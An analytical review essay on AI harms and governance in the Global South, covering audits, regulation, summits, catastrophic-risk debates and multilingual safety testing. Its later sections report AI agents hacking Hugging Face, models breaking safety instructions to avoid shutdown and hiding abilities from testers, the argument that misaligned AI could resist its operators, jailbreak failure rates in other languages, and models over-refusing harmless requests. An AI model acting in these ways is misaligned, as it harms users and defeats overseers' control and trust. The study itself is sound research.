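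Education research seems even less concerned with power. *Inteligencia artificial en la educación latinoamericana* (Pajuelo-Abanto, Carlos-Abanto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 articles, selected from 150 found by searching Scopus for work from 2024 and 2025 on AI, education and Latin America. The largest group, 17 articles, dealt with adopting AI in higher education. Ten dealt with ethics and policy, and nine with personalised teaching and the analysis of students' data.

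Seven of the 59 articles (11.9 per cent) addressed equity, inequality or gaps in access. This is surprisingly low given that the search terms included "inequality" and "equity", and the reviewers rejected articles that added nothing critical to the debate on inequality. The share among all the region's articles on AI in education could be even lower.

However, the reviewers may have reached the figure of seven by counting words in titles or abstracts. By the same method, five of the 59 articles on education do not refer to "education", and only eight have Latin America as their central context, although elsewhere in the review 52 are linked to the region. If so, an article could discuss poor students at length and not be counted among the seven.

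None of the 59 articles considered Indigenous people or migrants, and only two mentioned rural students. Even if the articles were a random sample, up to about 5 per cent of the wider literature could plausibly consider Indigenous people or migrants. But the shortage of research on Indigenous people seems real, since Correa Lucero and Martens found a similar gap in a very different literature.

The decolonial school therefore seems more like the best-known part of the region's research than a typical part. Its researchers often publish in English, and scholars at European universities, including Muldoon, Wu, Treré and Milan, have helped spread its ideas. Pajuelo-Abanto and colleagues warn of "technological coloniality", although inequality gets little attention in most of the articles they reviewed. Brazilian researchers have also surveyed AI guidelines and mapped the world's AI ethics papers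 without using a decolonial framework. Still, one study of organisations and another of education can't represent a region, and a random sample across disciplines and languages would give a better answer.

### Why so few systems get audited

Knowing what deployed systems do to people requires testing them, and this rarely happens. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, cite a count of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, 60 per cent of them designed in the past four years. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in the whole Global South over the past decade. (The title alludes to *Open Veins of Latin America*, Eduardo Galeano's 1971 history of how foreigners took the region's wealth.)

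Eticas, the auditing group behind the paper, carried out one of these audits on Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient is likely to get worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil and compared the system's predictions with the number of patients who died.

| | Men | Women |
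|---|---|---|
| Patients the system expected to die | 31.2% | 26.2% |
| Patients who died | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| Share of alerts that were correct, ages 18 to 39 | 67.9% | 39.3% |

The developers deliberately made the system over-predict deaths so that it would miss fewer. This causes many false alarms. Even if the system had flagged every patient who died, 44 per cent of the flagged men and 53 per cent of the flagged women would have survived. Some of these patients may have survived because staff acted on the alert, and records alone are not enough to distinguish them from false alarms.

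Robot Laura's alerts were less often correct for younger women, and the system was more likely to miss deaths among them. Its rate of missed deaths for women aged 18 to 39 was 1.43 times the audit's benchmark, above the limit of 1.25. The auditors recommended warning staff that the system underestimates these women's risk.

A second audit shows how a high accuracy figure can mislead. It covered a national system that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country and gives local officials monthly lists of those most at risk. The developers reported a figure of 0.94, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who enters a programme involving separation from the family above a randomly chosen child who does not.

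Only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated in this way, or 300 in 100,000. Among those 100,000, the system flags the 5,000 with the highest scores and finds 73 per cent of the 300, or 219. It misses the other 81, and about 96 per cent of the children it flags will not be separated. The list is still informative, because a flagged child is almost 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child. But an official who hears "0.94" will probably expect far fewer mistakes.

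Separation is also a poor proxy for harm. The developers tested five possible outcomes and chose separation because the model predicted it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, so the system may overlook the same children that officials always have. The system also gave Indigenous children higher risk scores than other children, although the developers had left Indigenous status out of the data. Eticas delivered this audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

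Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that audits are rare mainly because nobody is required to fund them. They found no major funder of AI in the Global South that requires independent evaluation, and report that less than 0.5 per cent of Brazil's national AI budget goes to oversight. They want development banks and foundations to require audits and to agree in advance to publish the results.

Eticas sells audits, so it would benefit from such a rule. Lack of money is only one obstacle to audits. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in Telangana, India, but was denied access. The child-welfare audit had money and access, but its findings stayed secret for six years. The proposal to agree on publication before an audit starts addresses that problem, but a government that refuses outside funding could still refuse auditors.

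The paper also argues that AI safety institutes cannot fill the gap because they test frontier models and ignore systems already in use. This claim is too sweeping, since the research programme linked to India's institute includes work on bias and tools for auditing algorithms. But to do what Eticas did, such an institute would need the power to inspect the systems that welfare offices and hospitals use.

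### Surveillance, gender and data centres

Latin American writers on surveillance often link it to dependence on foreign technology. Smart (2025), in *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, argues that the region depends on other countries for skills, infrastructure and even the wording of its laws. Companies such as Meta and Google can then profit from people's data with little supervision. Smart traces this concern to Chilean president Salvador Allende, who warned in 1972 that his country's capacity to create technology was "very insufficient" after a history of dependence.

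However, a local government committed the best-documented abuse in these sources. Buenos Aires was allowed to use facial recognition only to find people on a list of fugitives. Two civil society groups challenged the system in court, and court-ordered examinations in 2022 found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. A court ruled the system unconstitutional. Domestic ownership would not have prevented these searches, and the figures don't show whether the searches followed the racial lines that Quijano's theory would predict.

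Feminist research gives better evidence of such patterns. Treré and Milan describe a study of the stock-photo sites Getty Images and Shutterstock, in which Carrera found that tags on pictures of Black women often matched colonial stereotypes about sex, work and violence. These tags affect which pictures appear in searches.

In Salta, Argentina, officials used a system to predict which adolescents would become pregnant. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed the system's published method and found contaminated training data and a biased database. Contamination usually means that information from the test cases has leaked into training, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. A feminist critic might also ask why officials were scoring girls instead of improving access to contraception for everyone.

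Community-based researchers want local people to help decide what AI is for. Derechos Digitales' *Latin America in a Glimpse* (2025) draws on conversations with researchers, technologists and activists about education, gender and territory. In Latin American politics, "territory" often means both the land and a community's ties to it, so the word can cover disputes over mines, forests and water.

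Data centres have become part of these disputes because many use water for cooling. In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, residents opposed a Google data centre that would have drawn on a local aquifer during a long drought. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the centre's permit and required a new assessment that took climate change into account. Google later said it would restart the process with a design that used less water. Google got the original permit in 2020, before chatbots became popular, so the case is about cloud computing in general as much as AI.

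Legislators have paid less attention to these environmental harms. Smart analysed 77 AI bills and laws from 11 Latin American countries and identified environmental justice as a major gap. Argentina's Congress received at least 14 AI bills between August 2023 and December 2024. Several would punish people who use AI for sexual abuse or identity theft. Many copied the structure and language of foreign texts such as the European Union's AI Act. Brazil enacted a narrower law in April 2025 that increases the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI.

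### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024, with four senators recorded as voting against it (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The bill would create a national system of AI governance supervised by the data protection authority (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, planned to vote on it in May 2026 but did not (TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026). Congress then postponed the vote until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

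Some regulators have acted without waiting for the law. The federal medical council, for instance, has banned AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients.

*Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) examines the AI hearings held by Brazil's Chamber of Deputies between May and September 2025. The main topics were the balance between innovation and regulation, infrastructure and data centres, fundamental rights, copyright, and governance and digital sovereignty; catastrophic risk was not one of them.

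The choice of speakers probably influenced this list. Companies supplied 33.1 per cent of speakers, government 27.7 per cent, civil society 21.6 per cent and the scientific and technical community 15 per cent. No civil society groups spoke at the two August hearings on AI infrastructure, so lawmakers may have heard more about how to attract data centres than about what it is like to live near them.

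### Catastrophic risk in Spanish

The clearest Spanish-language example of work on catastrophic risk comes from the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which began in February 2023. It develops policy proposals for Spanish-speaking countries and connects officials with experts. ORCG's *América Latina y los riesgos catastróficos globales* focuses on AI, biological threats and sudden losses of sunlight, which could follow a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

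ORCG argues that people could misuse AI to intensify cyberattacks, develop biological weapons or manipulate others. It also argues that AI systems are likely to become more capable and autonomous while remaining hard to control, so they might eventually cause catastrophes on their own. ORCG supports this second claim with English-language work by Amodei, Carlsmith, Ngo and others, so its reasons for expecting a loss of control are the same as in the frontier debate.

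ORCG's more distinctive question is whether Latin American disaster management systems could cope with global disasters. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Transforming risk management* summarises the findings that the region is highly exposed to catastrophic risks, that its current efforts are limited, and that it should contribute to nuclear disarmament and the elimination of biological weapons. High exposure to catastrophic risks in general doesn't show that Latin America is especially exposed to AI risks, though. Better emergency planning could help after an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic, but it would do little to stop a developer abroad from losing control of a model.

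The field also appears short of money. Bas, ORCG's AI policy lead, and five colleagues published an emergency appeal for support on an effective altruism forum. The effective altruism movement has funded much of the research on catastrophic risk. ORCG focuses on Spanish-speaking countries, which leaves out Brazil. The closest Brazilian counterpart may be Corrêa and colleagues' complaint, published in English, that AI guidelines neglect long-term safety.

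## Do arguments about catastrophic AI risk apply in countries that do not build frontier models?

Researchers in Indonesia, Africa and Latin America write little about catastrophic risk. This could mean that the subject matters less in their countries, or only that few people there have had the time and money to study it. A pandemic or cyberattack planned with AI could cross any border, so people in countries without frontier models are exposed to at least some of the dangers. It is harder to say what their governments can do about these dangers, and whether they should address them before the harms AI already causes.

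### The case for putting present harms first

Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom define an existential risk as one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Singh and Vale challenge this approach in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the American research group AI Now Institute, apparently written in 2021. They object that it gives more weight to sudden, worldwide disasters, such as a superintelligent machine that escapes control. In their view, the harm a society suffers depends on both the event and how exposed and vulnerable its people are, so a shock that a rich country could absorb might ruin a poorer one.

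Singh and Vale describe military, economic and environmental dangers of this kind. They argue that Northern countries use autonomous weapons mainly against people in the South, and that these weapons have killed civilians. Companies may replace offshored workers with software in countries with little welfare for the unemployed. Mining for AI hardware and dumping old electronics do the most damage where environmental agencies are weak. Singh and Vale think talk of a far-off AI apocalypse distracts from these dangers, which they consider equal in magnitude and moral significance to the ones Bostrom describes.

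The claim that these dangers are equal in magnitude has little support, because it comes with no estimate of how many people each would harm. The comparison depends on the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is then 8 million deaths, nearly 7 million of them in the Global South, where about 85 per cent of humanity lives. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 8,000, and wars and lost livelihoods could easily matter more.

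The evidence on weapons also fits their North-against-South pattern less well than they suggest. They cite a 2021 report by United Nations experts on autonomous weapons in Libya. The experts named a Turkish drone used in a civil war and did not say whether it had killed anyone.

Orembo (2026), who works at Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, makes a more moderate case in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. She accepts that fears about deception, weapons and loss of control are legitimate, but she separates these model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it and where. Even if a model passes every frontier safety test, a lender can use it to shut informal workers out of credit, and a welfare office can use it to cut off payments without offering an appeal.

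Some failures belong to both categories. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a machine translation error in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A sentence telling patients they had received antibiotics became one telling them they had received insecticides. A developer could catch this by testing the model in Tigrinya, and a hospital could by having a bilingual nurse check the translation.

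### The case for influencing frontier AI now

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue that highly capable AI would make existing weaknesses in many Southern countries much more dangerous, and that concern about AI in general is not enough. They define highly capable AI as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years.

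| Danger | Why many Southern countries are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Economic decline | They depend on exports made with cheap labour, which AI could replace |
| Deadlier wars | Conflicts are frequent, and foreign powers supply weapons |
| Lasting dictatorship | Courts, privacy laws and civil society are often weak |
| Manipulation | People trust AI more and have had less schooling |
| Cultural subordination | Western data and values shape the models |
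| Mass death, possibly extinction | No special vulnerability; misaligned AI could threaten everyone |

Abungu and colleagues explain how AI could help a dictator. Rulers depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup. AI that did their work would remove this check on rulers, and it could also watch dissidents around the clock at little cost. To challenge this, a citizen would need an honest court and an enforced privacy law.

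On war, they argue that armed groups in poor countries could obtain advanced weapons even without the expertise and computing power to develop them. Foreign states could supply the weapons, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have reportedly supplied drones and other weapons in Sudan. Groups could also adapt commercial products or wait for prices to fall.

The argument about mass death is the standard one from alignment research. A system trained with flawed rewards may learn a goal that nobody intended. It can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. A capable enough system might therefore resist its operators and eventually disempower or kill people. This reasoning does not depend on where the victims live. Abungu and colleagues argue that such deaths in the Global South would be especially unjust, because other countries develop the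 technology and receive most of its benefits.

Better alignment could save humanity from AI that disobeys people and causes mass death, but it could also make repression more reliable, because a dictator needs AI that obeys. A government in the Global South that took the dangers of both misalignment and dictatorship seriously would need to ask whom an aligned system obeys.

Abungu and colleagues also disagree with Singh and Vale about future generations. Singh and Vale interpret Bostrom's concern for lost future value as concern for continued capital accumulation. Abungu and colleagues point out that many Southern communities have their own traditions of caring for people not yet born, and that extinction would violate them.

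They doubt that domestic rules can offer much protection, because people can reach a blocked online service through a virtual private network and the data centres that run it may be abroad. They add that, to their knowledge, no Southern regulator had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. That was too pessimistic. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and let it resume only after it agreed to changes.

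They propose expert groups on highly capable AI, national policies that address it, and coalitions to pressure AI companies and Western governments. There is clear evidence that Southern countries need more influence. According to figures cited by the United Nations panel, 118 countries, mostly in the South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

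But Abungu and colleagues say little about why a company in California would listen. Governments that control access to a large market have some bargaining power, as Brazil found, but that power is more useful for changing a product on sale than for changing how a company tests an unreleased model.

### The case for combining the two

Some writers think countries can prepare for extreme risks and ordinary harms together. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) introduces commentaries on AI safety from Africa, Southeast Asia, Oceania, the Caribbean and Latin America for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Okolo's definition of safety covers both biased algorithms and existential threats, but she thinks discussion has focused too much on existential threats, which she calls "speculative", and too little on harm to people now.

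Another Brookings commentary gives frontier risks more weight. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that poorer countries do not have to choose between safety and growth. They reason that countries with few resources suffer most when technology fails, so spending on safety protects development. In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The president declared a national emergency, and the attack cost about 2.4 per cent of a year's output.

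That attack did not need frontier AI, but frontier AI could make similar attacks easier. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Developers gave selected organisations early access to the newest models so that they could repair widely used software. A ministry in Costa Rica benefits from those repairs if it installs the updates. It gets less help with software written only for its own use, because perhaps nobody with access to the models is checking it.

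Wiaterek and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing. They credit the success of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, partly to strong security, which reassured users. But Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007 before the country had detailed rules for such services, so people who favour light regulation also cite it. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, is a better example of the harm of considering local dangers too late. Even so, a country can refuse to build a nuclear plant, which stands in one place under one government, but it cannot avoid a pandemic or a worldwide cyberattack by declining to use AI.

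### Is catastrophic risk still speculative?

Singh and Vale wrote before ChatGPT existed, and Okolo wrote in February 2025, so neither could consider what AI agents did in 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, so a more damaging attack could have affected many countries that build no frontier models.

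The United Nations panel reached similar conclusions about control in general. It found that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Overseers lack reliable ways to detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in a United Nations (2026) statement that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high.

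It is therefore no longer reasonable to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. But nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and we cannot infer from it how likely a failure is to grow from a break-in at one company into a disaster that kills millions. Similarly, the panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Any estimate of the probability of the worst outcomes can still fairly be called "speculative".

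Some of the harms that critics of the frontier agenda emphasise are also forecasts. Singh and Vale feared that automation would leave large parts of Southern populations without an income. The panel found mixed evidence on employment even in rich countries. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent relative to other jobs, while Danish data show almost no effect. Researchers know even less about AI's effect on informal work, which employs most people in many poor countries. Mass unemployment in those countries may still be more likely than extinction.

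### Does attention to one risk take it from another?

People who complain that frontier risks distract from present harms assume that attention is limited, but research papers provide little sign of this. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, the number of safety papers multiplied between 2020 and 2025 while the share of ethics papers stayed roughly steady. However, ethics research might have grown faster without the competition, and counts of papers do not measure funding or politicians' time.

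The assumption is more plausible for a small government. If a ministry has two people who understand AI and they spend a week at a meeting on biological weapons, they lose a week of work on welfare software. Abungu and colleagues concede that Southern governments are short of AI expertise and money, and have many other priorities.

Some work helps with both kinds of risk. A law that makes companies report serious incidents could cover a chatbot that helped a hacker and a hospital system that missed dying patients. Other tasks have little in common. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists and secure facilities, while auditing a welfare system requires case records and interviews with people who lost their benefits. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, which would let governments share specialists. Segun and colleagues made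 a similar proposal in 2025.

According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Kenya's special envoy on technology suggested at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that some scientists should study rogue AI. But the envoy thought the real existential threats to Africa were to democracy, social harmony and human agency.

This uses "existential" in a different sense from Bostrom's, since a country that loses its democracy can later regain it, but humanity can't recover from extinction. One of Abungu and colleagues' fears fits both senses. If AI made dictatorship permanent across the world, humanity would lose its prospects, which Bostrom's definition also counts as existential. Work on police surveillance in Kampala or Harare might then help prevent a catastrophe as well as a present harm.

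### Do disclosure rules work without courts and regulators?

Many safety proposals would require companies to publish what they know about their models. Orembo argues that these rules depend on functioning courts, strong data protection authorities, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and journalists who can expose failures. Without these conditions, a company can disclose a danger and face no consequences.

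Small weaknesses add up because several things must go right. Suppose a company's report reveals a dangerous flaw. Somebody has to notice it, a regulator has to act, and a court has to uphold the decision. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the report leads to a remedy about 73 per cent of the time. If each succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the figure is about 6 per cent. (These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that success at one step does not affect the next.)

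Disclosure in one country can still protect people in another. If a European regulator makes a developer fix an online model that helps users write malicious software, people in Malawi benefit too. But a European regulator has no reason to check how a Malawian lender uses the same model. Orembo's objection is therefore much stronger for deployment risks than for model risks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception because their developers cannot recall copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. A fix made in Europe may never reach the version in use in Malawi.

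African legislators have drafted some AI rules of their own, but the drafts have gaps. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports criticism that a 2023 Kenyan bill on AI and robotics lacks effective enforcement. A Nigerian bill calls for risk assessments but does not define risk levels, so companies could not tell from it which systems need the strictest checks.

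Okolo and Raji also compare the African Union's AI strategy with the European Union's AI Act. The African Union sorts risks by type into environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. The European Union sorts AI systems by severity, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and sets duties according to the level. The African Union's list reflects local concerns better and includes damage from mining and electronic waste, but it is only guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

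Rich countries have some of the same problems with frontier models. The United Nations panel found that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, and that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. Orembo points out that national AI safety institutes also depend on voluntary agreements with companies for access to models. A Kenyan borrower who wants to challenge a loan decision is probably much worse off than a German one, but Germany has less of an advantage over Kenya in checking what a frontier laboratory says about its newest model.

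### From Bletchley to Geneva

The names of the main AI summits show how governments' interests have shifted. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Wiaterek and colleagues write that frontier models dominated the discussion at Bletchley. In Paris, governments celebrated new investment and presented regulation as a possible obstacle.

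A separate summit on AI in Africa took place in Kigali in 2025. Wiaterek and colleagues found that its declaration emphasised development and contained comparatively little on systemic risk. This suggests that Northern fears of superintelligence are not the only reason present harms are neglected. African leaders had their own reasons to talk mostly about opportunities, as many Southern governments do in their AI strategies.

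BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described the New Delhi summit as the first opportunity for Global South leadership on AI governance. Wiaterek and colleagues had hoped that India would use the summit to connect development with renewed attention to the risks of advanced AI. At the session on Africa, speakers talked mainly about dependence on foreign companies, data extraction, and election disinformation, which often targets female politicians. This was one session of about an hour, so it is weak evidence about the whole summit.

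The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres argued that AI remains safe as it spreads between countries when they agree on how to test it, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo's account of the safety session suggests that countries had not agreed on what safety means. Scientists warned that frontier models can deceive people, some governments wanted compatible standards, and most Southern governments talked about power and capacity. A Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. South Africa called for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries.

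These critics object to who makes the rules and whose experience counts as evidence. None of them denies that frontier AI is dangerous. Costa Rica's science minister observed that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. Okolo had given an example in New Delhi, saying that a search for "Africa" in AI incident databases leads to material about African Americans. The South Centre (2026), a research organisation run by developing countries, had also asked the United Nations panel to consider how countries should share AI's benefits, a subject that a list of dangers would leave out.

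Eight of the panel's 40 members are from African countries, close to Africa's share of the world's population. At least three of the eight work at universities in North America or Europe, so the panel represents African nationals better than African institutions. In their preliminary report, the members warn both that AI could lead to catastrophic outcomes and that the South is especially exposed because it relies on foreign software and has fewer means to prevent or repair damage.

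The claim about exposure is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin in places. When the panel first states that the South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, it cites only a paper about a dataset of cultural stereotypes, not misuse. The panel acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it cannot assess the autonomous weapons that worry Singh and Vale or the deadlier wars that Abungu and colleagues expect, which are two of the dangers that matter most in this debate.

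### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that people in many Southern countries are more hopeful about AI than the scholars who write about them. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which people in developing countries were more optimistic about AI than people elsewhere. In a 2023 study led by Nicole Gillespie, people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in the Global North did. They trusted it even when they feared particular risks, so general optimism about AI does not show that they would dismiss a specific danger. These surveys also predate the most capable AI agents.

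Advocates of AI safety interpret this trust differently. Abungu and colleagues see it as a weakness that manipulative AI could exploit, while Wiaterek and colleagues see it as an asset that good safety rules could preserve. Both could be right, since people who trust AI will more readily adopt both useful and harmful systems.

*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) describes a gloomier outlook, in which Africans fear job losses, data colonialism and dependence on the West. But the paper reviews 150 English-language studies and reports and includes no poll of its own, so it is better evidence of what scholars and officials worry about than of what the public thinks.

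Many people may have no settled view. At the New Delhi session, Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance presented a survey in which 75 per cent of South Africans knew very little about AI. Gaffley thought it could be some time before people in Africa can say what they want from the technology, because many do not know it exists.

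## Do alignment methods and values carry over to other languages and cultures?

In the best current models, safety training seems to work about as well in Swahili or Bengali as in English, though many smaller and openly available models are still less safe in languages with little digital text. Values are harder to carry over. People who understand a question equally well can still disagree about the right answer, and the usual training method favours the majority view.

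### How a model learns from people's preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which teaches it grammar and many facts but not which answers people want. They then show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one variant, another AI model compares the answers using a written list of principles.

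Reward models usually assume that a rater's choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(rater prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad when her parents want her at home. Answer X tells her the decision is hers, and answer Y advises her to reach an agreement with her family first. Of 100 raters, 90 prefer X, while 10, all from one culture, prefer Y. The formula matches this split if X scores ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, above Y. The gap would be the same if the 10 came from ten different cultures, because the reward model has no information about the raters.

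How often the finished model gives X depends on how hard the developer pushes it towards high scores. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from the original model, and the strength of this penalty is often written β. If the original model gave X and Y equally often, ideal training makes X e^(2.2/β) times as likely as Y. With β = 1, the model gives X 90 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5 the odds are 81 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are about 3.5 billion to 1, so practically everyone gets X, including people from the culture whose raters all preferred Y.

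Hiring more raters from that culture doesn't solve the problem. With 30 more of them, X still wins by 90 to 40. With 100 more, Y wins by 110 to 90, and a developer who optimizes the score hard enough ends up with a model that gives everyone Y. The score could instead depend on who is asking, but then the model would have to be told the woman's culture or infer it, and it would give her Y even if she, like many people, disagreed with the prevailing view in her culture.

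Raters may not express their own values. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) argues that the firms supplying ratings make workers apply the AI company's values, sometimes by withholding pay. If so, a company could hire all its raters in Nairobi and still not train its model on Kenyan values.

### Are models less safe in other languages?

Researchers usually test whether alignment carries over by sending a model the same harmful requests in several languages and counting how often it complies. Most safety research does not make this comparison. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as many on English as on Chinese. The gap between English and other languages grew from 5 papers to 83. Only five of 24 leading models came with a report describing work on multilingual safety.

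Yong and colleagues also distinguish average scores from worst-case scores. If a model gives unsafe answers 2 per cent of the time in nine languages and 30 per cent of the time in a tenth, its average is only 4.8 per cent, far below the rate that speakers of the tenth language face.

AI safeguards used to fail far more often in some languages than in others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a widely used model's safeguards failed less than 1 per cent of the time in English and 79 per cent of the time in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing.

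The gap in safety between languages has since closed for some models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in ten languages. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 24.5 per cent of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2 per cent in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The table shows the difference for seven of the models.

| Model | Unsafe answers in low-resource languages, compared with high-resource ones |
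|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3 points fewer |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 points fewer |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.1 points fewer |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 points more |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.8 points more |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8B) | 9.4 points more |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17.4 points more |

Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is within one point of equality, but they report a gap of more than one point for Gemini 3 Pro. The harmful requests come from MultiJail, a public test set that is several years old, so developers may have trained their models to refuse these requests. The gap could be wider on new ones.

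Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran the same test set on 61 configurations of 16 models. In 22 configurations, including every configuration of Grok, the model failed more often in English than in any other language. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0 per cent of the time in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. GPT and Claude models were still mostly safer in English. Some requests were harder to handle safely in particular languages, but poor translation explained only about 1 per cent of this variation.

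*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a newer benchmark, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores across four languages, including English, so the test is now too easy to reveal any differences between languages in the best models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three.

Small models matter because hospitals, charities and start-ups with little money often use them. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that the small Llama 3.1 model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 requests in English, but to 35 of 375 requests (9.3 per cent) in five other languages. The worst result was in Yoruba, where another AI model judged 24 per cent of the answers on one part of the test unsafe. That is only six answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked them.

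Many people in the Global South also mix languages within a sentence. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise their group's studies, mostly of open models. In one study, the average failure rate rose from about 9 per cent in English to about 69 per cent in mixed-language text. A correction that restored the model's attention to the dangerous words recovered about 80 per cent of the lost safety. If that recovery applied to those averages, the failure rate would still be about 21 per cent, more than twice the English rate.

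Models can also be too cautious. Lee and colleagues found that some models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and found that 18.7 per cent of answers were unsafe and another 18.4 per cent were refusals. A woman in Bihar who asks about a dangerous drug interaction may be worse off with a refusal than with an answer that carries a small risk.

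### What can local training data change?

Part of the language gap comes from preference training itself. *MPO* (2025) compared the scores that three small models implicitly gave to safe and unsafe answers, and found smaller differences in lower-resource languages. By the formula above, a difference of 2.2 favours the safe answer 90 per cent of the time, but a difference of 0.5 favours it only 62 per cent of the time. (The numbers are illustrative.)

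Early attempts to fix this by training in the neglected languages had little success. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that preference training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, while training in low-resource ones brought little or no improvement. One likely reason is that models of that time were too weak in those languages to learn from the examples.

Models are getting better at translation in low-resource languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score rises from 0.33 among the earliest models tested to 0.51 among later ones, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for high-resource languages rises only from 0.82 to 0.85.

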